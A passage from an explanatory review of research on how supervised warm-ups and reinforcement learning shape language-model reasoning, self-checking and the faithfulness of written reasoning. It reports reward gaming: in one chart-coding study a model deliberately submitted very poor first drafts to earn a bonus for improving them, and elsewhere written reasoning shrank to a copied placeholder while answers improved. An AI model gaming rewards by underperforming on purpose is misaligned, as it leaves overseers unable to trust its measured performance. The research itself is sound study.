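There is some reason for caution about the size of the gain. A second GRPO-only run, which switched to a new set of tasks and restarted the optimizer after 40 steps, finished at 76.5% on ALFWorld. That was 10 points below the other GRPO-only run, a gap as large as on-policy warm-up's lead over direct GRPO. But with a second random seed, average success on new tasks during the GRPO stage was still 9.5 points higher after on-policy warm-up than after GRPO warm-up. The comparison with SFT is less even, since the student received two updates per step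 during on-policy warm-up and only one during SFT.

Much of the benefit of on-policy warm-up was faster learning in the GRPO stage. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the student started that stage lower after on-policy warm-up (46.8%) than after GRPO warm-up (56.0%), but it gained 41.8 points in the first 20 steps, compared with 11.4 after GRPO warm-up. When the GRPO stage lasted 100 steps instead of 60, SFT on successful attempts nearly matched on-policy warm-up on familiar tasks (95.2% against 96.2%) but was further behind on new ones (92.6% against 96.5%).

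Qiao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a better start. Let p_S and p_T be the success rates of the student and the teacher on a task, and let ε be the KL divergence between them, added up over every token in the student's attempts. Then:

|p_S − p_T| ≤ √(ε / 2)

If the teacher succeeds 46% of the time and ε is 0.02, the student must succeed at least 36% of the time. But ε is the divergence over a whole attempt, and attempts during the ALFWorld warm-up averaged about 1,900 tokens, so the divergence per token would have to average about 0.00001. The actual training used only the teacher's most likely token, not its full set of probabilities. The formula explains why matching the teacher on the student's own attempts should help, but it doesn't guarantee the measured gains.

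The experiments on repeated mistakes are more informative. After SFT on the teacher's attempts, 10.1% of the student's actions in ALFWorld were invalid commands it had already tried, compared with 3.2% after on-policy warm-up. The researchers then removed the teacher's corrections only where the student repeated an invalid command, which affected about 0.35% of the tokens in its responses. Over the first 20 GRPO steps, the gain on familiar tasks was 34.6 points, compared with 42.0 when they removed a similar number of corrections at random. So the warm-up taught the student both a format and what to do after an action had failed.

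For Qwen3-4B, the method took 27.3 GPU-hours, including the teacher's computation, slightly less than the 29.6 to 31.4 for the alternatives with a separate warm-up stage. For Qwen3-1.7B, it took slightly more GPU time than a GRPO warm-up. It also needs a teacher that can score the student's tokens, which commercial models don't always allow. Both students had already learned from larger Qwen3 models in a similar way, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model without that preparation.

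### Can supervised training alone match RL?

If examples can teach more than a format, enough of them might produce the same general skill as RL. Many researchers have doubted this, because models trained by SFT on mathematics often improve less on other subjects than models trained by RL. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, 2026) argue that these comparisons usually give SFT too little data, or data from the wrong source.

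Researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other areas, including science, planning and everyday reasoning. The base model averaged 33.8%, and reinforcement learning (RL) raised this to 43.8%. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared training on solutions from Qwen3-14B with training on solutions from the RL-trained model. They also varied the number of solutions, from one correct solution per problem to as many attempts as the model had made during RL.

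| Source of SFT examples | One correct solution per problem | As many attempts as in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With enough data from the right source, SFT matched RL. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, a gap about as large as the uncertainty from the test questions alone. Hou and colleagues describe that mixture as better than RL, but they didn't repeat the training runs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL scored 42.5%.

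Answer format seems to explain a good part of the original gap. MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tests, offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1%, which suggests the scoring program often failed to extract its answer. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, RL's lead over that model shrinks from 8.9 points to about 3.0, and its lead over SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions, also one per problem, shrinks from 5.1 to about 1.6.

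The content of the solutions still appears to matter. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods they used, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found that larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods. When they removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the trained model used those methods less often on other subjects. For the same amount of computation, repeating a smaller set of solutions also worked less well than using a larger set of distinct ones. About 98,000 of the 138,000 attempts in the largest set ended in wrong answers, yet adding them improved the results.

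This comparison is between SFT and RL from base models, so it doesn't show that an instruction-tuned model needs a cold start. It also doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because the best examples for Qwen2.5-7B came mostly from a version of the model that had already gone through RL. DeepSeek similarly used R1-Zero's solutions for R1's cold start, and the GLM-V Team added examples from its RL checkpoints to later cold starts. In all three cases, a model trained with RL produced solutions that were then used to train another model with SFT.

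## Do models learn to check before acting without being shown how?

Experiments since DeepSeek-R1-Zero support the claim that direct RL can make checking common if the starting model already checks occasionally and its checks help. The resulting checks are often crude, though, and a model's scores can rise a long way without them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself had stopped partway through a solution, written "wait" and tried again. This "aha moment" suggested a broader claim, that RL alone could teach a model to check its work.

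### What counts as a check?

A model can check in words by rereading the question, redoing a sum, or backtracking to an earlier step. It can also check by acting to get new information, such as running a test on its code or searching before it answers. Unlike a check in words, which relies on the same model that made the mistake, a test gives a result from outside the model.

The easiest way to measure how often a model checks its work in writing is to count phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify", as DeepSeek-AI did, but this can be very misleading. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints an example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model miscalculated 951 − 48 as 885, wrote "wait", went back a step, reached 933 and declared that the solution. It then submitted an expression that equals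 −1,377. A word count would record this as backtracking. It would also miss a model that solved the problem again by another method without using any of the counted phrases.

A second language model can read the transcripts and label the checks, including those that lack a telltale word. But its labels may reflect style, as GPT-5's grades partly did in *ASTER*, and they can vary when it reads the same transcript again.

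Logs of tool calls and revisions show what a model did, but not whether it was useful. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. When they added a bonus for improving on the first draft, the second draft scored higher on 87.5% of the test charts because the model had learned to submit very poor first drafts.

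### Direct RL on eight puzzles

Cai and colleagues used direct RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, separately on each of eight kinds of puzzle. The model received a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, with no specific reward for checking.

| Puzzle | Before training | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|
| List Functions (infer the rule that changes one list into another) | 19.9 | 71.2 |
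| Self Reference (statements about each other's truth) | 13.4 | 64.8 |
| Color Cube Rotation | 28.6 | 62.9 |
| Countdown | 0.4 | 47.9 |
| Advanced Geometry | 1.5 | 30.9 |
| Arc 1D (infer the rule that changes a row of coloured cells) | 1.8 | 23.4 |
| Zebra Puzzles (work out who lives where from clues) | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model improved a great deal on six of the eight puzzles. On most of the puzzles, its solutions went straight from the question to the answer without backtracking. On List Functions, for example, it would name a rule such as "reverse the list", apply it and stop, and its responses became shorter as training went on. This description comes from reading a few outputs by hand, so it doesn't measure how often the model checked its work. Response lengths are consistent with it, however. After direct RL, responses on Arc 1D averaged only about 119 tokens.

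Countdown was the exception. Responses grew longer and the model did go back and try again, but not systematically. In one response, it had to make 194 from 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. It tried seven combinations, wrote after nearly every one that it needed a different approach, and started over each time. Two of the seven repeated earlier combinations with the numbers in a slightly different order. It reached 193 twice, but it never tried division, which gives the answer (45 × 8 ÷ 2 + 14), and it ended without a solution. A structured search would have gone back one step from a near miss and changed only that step.

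The rise on Countdown from 0.4% is surprising because a model starting there would rarely succeed even once in a group of eight attempts. Formatting may partly explain the rise. The scoring program rejected any expression containing an equals sign, so the model may have been better at arithmetic than its starting score suggests. On Sudoku, by contrast, the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for a well-formatted wrong answer.

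### Adding backtracks to the examples

Cai and colleagues wrote programs to generate demonstrations of backtracking so they could test their effect. For Countdown and Sudoku, a solver explored the possible steps as a branching tree. The simplest example followed the correct path from start to finish. To add one backtrack, the program inserted a wrong branch, a sentence marking it as a dead end, and a return to the last good step. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with a fixed number of backtracks, then applied RL.

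These are the final scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Puzzle | Direct RL | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 23.4 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Countdown | 47.9 | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |

On Arc 1D, the examples helped a lot, but including backtracks in them didn't. The examples drew on a small set of hand-written rules, so the model mainly needed to learn which rules to try. On Countdown, one backtrack per example worked best, including for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-2B. With three backtracks, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than with direct RL. One likely drawback of backtracks is that SFT also teaches the model the mistakes that precede each recovery.

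Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need examples with more backtracks. Sudoku gives this some support, because an example without backtracks fills in the right digit even where several were possible, so it shows the result of a search but not how to search. But the 3-billion-parameter model scored zero with one backtrack, 28.9% with five and zero with ten, and the two zeros look more like failed runs than a smooth effect of difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results are steadier, at 11.8%, 20.8%, 32.1% and 28.0%.

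Backtracking phrases alone were not enough. When the researchers shuffled the best examples so that each solution followed the wrong question, RL barely improved the model. The attempt that ended in −1,377 came from one of these runs.

It is less clear whether the benefit extends beyond puzzles. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 20.8% after training on the dataset's own solutions and 25.7% after training on versions with one backtrack each. A much stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the backtracks, so clearer explanations could account for some of the gain.

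### Longer responses without more checking

Many reports of direct RL treat increasing response length as a sign that the model has begun to reflect. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested this on ten base models from several families, including Llama3-8B, two Mistral models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models differed in how they behaved during training, and longer responses did not reliably come with more verification, according to the literature review in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

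Responses can grow longer for a reason unrelated to checking. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0029 when the answer is 200 tokens long, but only −0.00029 when it is 2,000 tokens long. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, so a model that fails often can learn to produce them. Yin and colleagues report that an earlier study of R1-Zero-style training by Liu and colleagues traced part of GRPO's effect to this bias.

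*SimpleRL-Zoo* also found "aha moments" in small models outside the Qwen family, so the behaviour is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen, whose base models already followed instructions and reflected on their answers before RL. However, all ten models it trained were base models. An instruction-tuned model might start with more or fewer of these habits, depending on its tuning examples.

RL may work better on some models than others partly because they start with different habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four habits in Qwen and Llama models, including verification, backtracking and setting subgoals. According to Cai and colleagues' summary, RL brought large gains for Qwen but only marginal ones for Llama, and models with such habits learned faster. On this account, Llama gained less because it lacked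 habits for RL to reinforce.

Cai and colleagues' scores fit that account only loosely. After training on examples with one backtrack each, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached 63.0% on Countdown, close to the 69.7% of the Qwen model of the same size. But the two models also scored close together, at 37.6% and 38.9%, after training on examples without backtracks. Any suitable cold start, even one without backtracking, may have closed the gap between them.

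### When the task supplies a second look

Tang and colleagues' chart experiment is a cleaner test of checking in practice, because each revision follows a real result. Their model, which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote Python code to reproduce a chart. The system ran the code and returned either the picture or the error message, with a request to keep modifying the code. This set-up forced the model to look again, so it only had to learn to use the second look well, not to discover that looking again was a good idea.

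Before training, the model made poor use of the chance to revise. The average score for text, colours, layout and chart type rose from 56.2 on the first draft to 57.2 on the second, but this was because some code that had crashed now ran. On charts that rendered both times, the second draft scored 0.36 points lower on average.

Ordinary RL gave the model little incentive to revise. Even after a cold start, its changes to working code did more harm than good on average, so copying the first draft was safer. When the researchers trained it by comparing whole two-draft attempts with one another, the model repeated its code 46.9% of the time and improved only 3.4% of the charts.

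Holding the first draft fixed worked better. For each chart, the model wrote one draft and then eight revisions of it. GRPO compared the eight revisions, so any difference in reward had to come from the revision. After this stage, the model improved 14.4% of the charts and made 8.4% worse. A final stage trained the first draft and the revision together.

The full procedure also worked on the original model, without a cold start:

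| Cold start | First draft | Second draft | Average change when both rendered | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 84.9 | +0.53 | 36.3% |
| Charts paired with code | 82.3 | 84.8 | +0.02 | 13.1% |
| Charts paired with code, then two-draft examples | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 21.6% |

Without any demonstrations, the model learned to correct its charts about as well as the fully cold-started model, and it finished 1.1 points behind that model. A cold start on single drafts was worse for self-correction than no cold start, apparently because it taught the model to repeat itself. The model did learn useful checking without being shown how, although the researchers had to design the training around it.

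The demonstrations did change how the model reasoned. With the full cold start, it described the differences between the two images and listed what to fix before it wrote code. Without it, the reasoning was short and abstract. Tang and colleagues believe the detailed lists improved performance, but they didn't test this by removing the lists. During the fixed-draft stage of the cold-started run, the list grew to about 30 items and then shrank to around four as the model dropped incorrect items, so a short list isn't necessarily a poor one.

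The gains were also small and not always visible. The researchers looked at every chart whose score had improved in the second draft and could easily see the improvement in 76.5% of them.

### Thinking around tool calls

Rechecking is more impressive when nothing in the task requires it. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve competition mathematics with a Python tool that it could use or ignore. They deliberately left reasoning out of the supervised stage, which used 165,000 examples of function calls, 30,000 of instruction following and 27,000 of ordinary chat. Of the function-call examples, 48,000 were programming problems rewritten as calls to a coding tool. The model therefore had a cold start in tool use but not in mathematical reasoning.

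The model's scores suggest that SFT added little reasoning. After SFT, it solved 3.3% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025, and its score on an easier set of problems fell slightly, from 62.0% to 57.4%. RL on mathematics then raised its scores to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.8% on AIME 2025 in 510 steps.

To see how the trained model worked, Shang and colleagues sampled 64 transcripts and marked the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Many were in phrases such as "but before" and "double-check". Others were clustered just after the tool returned a result, where the model was interpreting the output or working out why its code had crashed. Tokens in the code mostly had low entropy.

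One of the printed transcripts shows both the habit and its limits. The problem asked for the number of ways to colour a three-by-three grid under certain rules, and the model's program returned 24. The model went back through the rules one by one, confirming that the code covered each of them, which was a sensible check. It then proposed running the code again in case the result was "a one-time anomaly". The program involved no randomness, so an exact rerun would have given 24 whether or not the code was right. (Shang and colleagues describe the second program as an alternative version, which would be a better test.)

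The transcripts can't show how much of this behaviour RL added, because there is no comparable analysis of the model before RL. The selection of training attempts also encouraged tool use indirectly, though it didn't favour checking as such. For each problem, the researchers generated 32 attempts and kept 16, favouring correct attempts with few failed tool calls. They treated a correct attempt with no tool calls as if half its calls had failed, so attempts that used the tool well were more likely to be kept.

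A failed experiment gives some indirect evidence that the checks were useful. Shang and colleagues tried to discourage repetitive solutions by keeping fewer correct attempts that contained repeated phrases, and the model's scores fell. They found that this repetition filter had caught pairs of similar tool calls with different inputs, which the model had made to verify a result. The filter presumably caught other things too, so the drop in scores doesn't measure the value of checking alone.

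The same method worked on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct without any added SFT. After 700 steps, the model scored 69.4% on AIME 2024 and 57.3% on AIME 2025. ReTool, which gave a Qwen2.5 model of the same size a cold start on reasoning with code, reached 67.0% and 49.3% in 400 steps. This is good evidence that direct RL can teach an instruction-tuned model to reason with a tool, but Shang and colleagues analysed reflection only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

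The habit also did not keep training stable indefinitely. When the 14-billion-parameter run continued past step 510, its reward collapsed. Longer responses did not prevent the collapse, and neither did more tool calls or a higher sampling temperature.

### A restart that had to be taught

Some forms of checking did not appear without demonstrations. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which one model acts as both a planner, which breaks a problem into steps and comments on progress, and a solver, which does the calculations. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

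When trained with an existing method called ReMA, the solver stopped contributing. Asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE", the planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 2,520, twice the correct number. The solver, which should have caught the mistake, returned a blank reply and then repeated 2,520.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to how the method weighted each turn. It divided an attempt's contribution by its number of turns, so each turn in a successful two-turn conversation counted twice as much as one in a successful four-turn conversation. Conversations in which the solver did nothing were shorter, so training favoured them. They argue that training also favours shorter conversations among failed attempts, but their formula implies the opposite, because it penalises each turn of a two-turn failure twice as much as each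 turn of a four-turn failure. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

They also wanted the solver to recognize when its earlier replies had misled it. They gave it a restart marker, a signal to discard those replies, gather the planner's instructions and begin again. The untuned models had difficulty doing this, so the researchers had GPT-4o insert several bad steps, followed by a restart, into existing worked solutions. After SFT on these examples, RL rewarded a restart if hiding the earlier replies made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

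The models may still have been able to reconsider their work. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took a model already trained with ReMA and changed only its instructions, to explain when to restart. Accuracy rose by about 8% on two sets of competition problems. The model could evidently use the procedure when told to but seldom did so otherwise. A newly invented marker is also an extreme case, because a model that has never seen it is very unlikely to produce it at the right moment.

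Restarting helped modestly. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter system's score fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30, and from 52.3% to 50.6% on a larger set of olympiad problems. The one restart the researchers print in full didn't correct anything. The solver had already found the four points where two parabolas cross a circle, and it listed the same four after restarting.

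### How outcome rewards make a rare habit common

Either RL creates the habit of checking, or it makes an existing habit more frequent. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, usually called amplification. Yin and colleagues cite two studies that found reflection before any RL. Liu and colleagues saw it in the outputs of some base models. Zhu and colleagues examined models' internal activations and found a capacity for reflection that the models rarely used. Cai and colleagues also suspect that the scattered self-corrections on Countdown came from pretraining.

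Reinforcement learning could amplify checking even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model checks its work in 2% of its attempts at a problem, and succeeds 60% of the time when it checks and 30% when it doesn't. In 1,000 attempts, 12 of the 20 with a check succeed, as do 294 of the 980 without one. Checking therefore appears in 2% of the attempts but in 12 of the 306 successes, or 3.9%.

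Now suppose that each round of training makes the model's next attempts resemble its successes. If c is the share of attempts with a check, the new share is:

c′ = 0.6c / (0.6c + 0.3(1 − c))

Each round doubles the ratio of checked to unchecked attempts:

| Rounds of training | Attempts with a check | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 30.6% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 41.9% |
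| 10 | 95.4% | 58.6% |

At the start, the mean reward is 0.306. Attempts in which the model checks before acting earn an average of 0.294 more than this, and unchecked attempts earn 0.006 less. Training therefore makes checking more common, slowly at first and then quickly, which could look like a sudden discovery. Overall success nearly doubles because the model checks more often, although it has become no better at either kind of attempt. GRPO learns from failures as well as successes, and its speed depends on settings such as the learning rate, but it also makes checking more common.

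The same arithmetic explains some of the failures. If the model never checks, c is zero and stays there, which is roughly the case for a model given an unfamiliar restart marker. Even if the model checks in 2% of attempts, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain a check, so a much rarer habit might not spread within a normal run. And if checking lowers the success rate, training makes it rarer. Chart revisions became rarer under ordinary RL because changing working code usually made it worse.

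The calculation also implies that RL will make checking more common if checked attempts succeed more often, whatever the reason. If a model tends to write "let me verify" when it has already found the right answer, RL will make the phrase more common even if the verification does nothing. A rise in checking during training therefore doesn't show that the checks correct errors.

Tang and colleagues provide the best before-and-after figures. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's second drafts improved 8.1% of the charts that rendered both times and made 13.9% worse. In the final cold-started model, the figures were 7.3% and 4.5%. Useful revisions became no more frequent, while harmful ones fell by two-thirds. Judging by these figures, much of what the model learned was when not to revise. It may also have become better at finding mistakes, since its first drafts were much better by then and left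 less to fix.

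## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't require a model to use the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on that reasoning when RL starts from instruction-tuned models without a cold start. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, none of which had been trained to write out its thinking before answering.

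### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance is a measure of how much the model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short. The researchers take a finished piece of reasoning with T tokens, keep only the first k, and make the model answer immediately. They record p_k, the probability that the model now gives to the answer it originally gave, and compare it with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning. They repeat this at every cut and take the average:

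CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two probabilities are. It treats each probability as a weighted coin, defines a third coin at their midpoint, and averages the KL divergences of the first two coins from the third. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 for the first 90% of the reasoning, and 0.95 from then on. The midpoint of the two probabilities is 0.525, the KL divergences from it are about 0.41 and 0.45, and their average is 0.43. Cuts in the last tenth of the reasoning contribute nothing, so causal importance is 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.39. If the probability is 0.95 from the beginning, causal importance is 0 because the reasoning doesn't change it.

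Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word, then give the remaining text to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed the scores.

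Using both measures makes sense because a pure guess can have high causal importance. If a model gives ten answers equal probability and writes one down near the end of its reasoning, the probability of that answer jumps from 0.1 to nearly 1, as in the example above. But once the researchers delete the written answer, the remaining reasoning doesn't help the second model find it, so sufficiency is low.

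Sufficiency can also underrate correct reasoning. If the reasoning never restates the numbers in the question, it may be impossible to follow without the question, and would score 0.

### What direct RL did on 40 tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that includes arithmetic, ciphers, matrix manipulation and small logic grids. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks that the model could already sometimes solve. They trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples per task, using eight rollouts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

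Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks finished with a score below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. The results show that accuracy can improve while the link between reasoning and answer weakens, but the tasks are split too evenly to show that direct RL generally weakens that link.

On some puzzles, the written reasoning almost disappeared. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with greater-than signs between the cells, the Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt, before its answer. On a small version of Sudoku, the Qwen model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and gave its answer without writing out any deductions.

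One possible cause of the uninformative reasoning is GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct answers and could shrink the reasoning. The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5 models on five of the tasks with Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division. The reasoning was about as uninformative as with GRPO, so length bias probably isn't the main cause.

The starting model matters more. Tasks that began with higher causal importance tended to end with it too (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the pattern was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). This fits the view that RL amplifies habits the model already has. A model that starts out writing vague plans gets rewarded for them whenever its answer happens to be right.

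Model size also made a difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance still ended near 0 on some tasks.

### Do these tasks need written steps?

A low score may be harmless if the task doesn't need written reasoning. People don't write out steps to count the letters in a short word, and a model may be able to do harder tasks than that without writing out steps.

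Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same model again with a prompt that made it answer straight away. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that skipped the reasoning did about as well, averaging roughly 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned finished 18 points ahead. So the two measures do reflect whether the reasoning improved accuracy, and where both were low, it added nothing.

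Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on puzzle tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On most tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell. In a separate run on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is a good reason not to apply the puzzle results directly to mathematics, where most of the well-known direct-RL runs have taken place.

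However, a further experiment makes it hard to argue that the low-scoring tasks didn't need reasoning. The researchers picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to 0, including futoshiki, small Sudoku, rotating a matrix and counting the 1s in a binary number. They had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the reasoning, but not the final answers, from 0, 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, and applied the same RL as before.

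| Expert solutions before RL | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% after direct RL, but reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of expert solutions. Written steps could therefore have helped on these tasks, but the model didn't learn to write useful ones through direct RL and achieved only what it could without them.

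Two examples had a surprisingly large effect. Two solutions can't teach a model to solve eight kinds of puzzle, so they probably worked mainly by showing the model that it should write down each step. The format-only cold start on eight wrong sums worked in a similar way. Going from 8 examples to 64 probably taught the model more than style, since causal importance also rose.

Two things inflate the comparison a little. The researchers chose these eight tasks because direct RL had scored so badly on them, so a fresh run might have done somewhat better by chance. They also told o3-mini to make sure a verifier could follow its reasoning, which is close to asking it for high sufficiency. Neither seems enough to explain the gain in accuracy or the rise in causal importance from 0.05 to 0.4.

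### Paying for the reasoning directly

Changing the reward can also be a remedy, even without a cold start. Yu and colleagues also trained without the expert solutions, adding either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the usual reward for a correct answer. (To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten cuts instead of at every token.) Each addition raised the score it rewarded and generally raised the other too. Final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. Three more runs with the causal importance reward gave a similar result, though accuracy rose more slowly at first.

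A model could score higher on sufficiency without reasoning better by copying the question into its reasoning. To check for this, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question from the same outputs and rescored them, and sufficiency still improved.

Asked to rotate a matrix 810 degrees clockwise, the model trained with the ordinary reward correctly reduced this to 90 degrees. It then gave a general recipe, to transpose the matrix and reverse the order of the rows, which rotates a matrix anticlockwise. The model trained with the sufficiency reward wrote out the transposed matrix, reversed each row and got the right result, in steps that a reader could check line by line.

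Neither causal importance nor sufficiency requires the reasoning steps to be true. Asked how many swaps would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate, the model trained for causal importance wrote two long lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557. The model trained for sufficiency wrote an orderly argument but answered −1, which is impossible for a number of swaps.

When the extra reward for reasoning has a weight of 1, which the researchers found worked best, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. If every answer in a group is wrong, the ordinary reward gives GRPO no training signal, but the extra reward still trains the model to write explicit steps. That may be why the added rewards made the reasoning look better on very hard tasks without reliably improving accuracy.

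Unlike a cold start, the extra reward needs no expert solutions. It made the existing reasoning more explicit, but on the eight hard tasks, the expert solutions also made the model considerably better at the puzzles.

### What a truncation test can miss

An answer can depend on the written reasoning even when causal importance is low. Suppose a model works out the answer in the first fifth of its text and confirms it in the rest. If the probability of the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.95 at that point, causal importance is 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09. That is below 0.1, even though the answer depended entirely on the first fifth.

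Reasoning models write a lot of this redundant text. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral Small, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each candidate answer. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. A truncation test would give such models lower scores because of this extra text.

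This objection is weaker for the lowest scores in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The traces with those scores were mostly short and vague, and a single sentence that restates the rules of Sudoku can't contain a solution in its first fifth. Longer traces tended to have higher causal importance.

Truncation shows only that a model didn't need its reasoning, and the model might still use that reasoning when it is available. Altering a step is a better test of whether the model was following it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that reason before rating image quality, cites work by Jia and Mu in which answers followed a corrupted step less often after training for reasoning. That is consistent with the truncation results, though it isn't specific to direct RL.

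### Do self-checks find errors?

The evidence on self-checks bears on a more specific version of the same question, whether stopping to check its work leads a model to correct a wrong answer.

Doubts about this began within weeks of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's release. For *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to base models from several families before any RL and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because models often used it without actually rechecking anything. Every model they tabulated except Llama-3.1-8B used such phrases, and Qwen2.5 models used them most. The same team later reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that R1-Zero's base model also had "aha moments" before RL.

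One study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses found that some reflections confirmed a right answer and some corrected a mistake, while others turned a right answer into a wrong one or went round in circles until the response ended. It calls the last two kinds superficial. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended with a wrong answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a model gets most problems wrong, most of its phrases of any kind will be in wrong responses.

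In their pilot study, Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that RL turns superficial reflection into useful reflection, although the study is often cited as debunking the "aha moment". They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on Countdown. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned the answer format, and its responses got shorter. After that, it tried more combinations per problem, and both reward and response length rose. Their evidence for useful reflection is the rising reward and longer correct responses, but they didn't count how many reflections fixed something before and after training.

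d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did follow reflections through training, and they started from instruction-tuned models. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B and saved checkpoints every 50 steps. GPT-4o then labelled responses in which the model visibly abandoned one approach for another. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

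| Starting model | Responses with a change of approach | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Much of the gap arises because models change course more often on hard problems. For the smallest model, the gap was 18 points overall but about 8 between attempts at the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, since a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. It matters more for direct RL that these changes didn't become more common or more useful during training.

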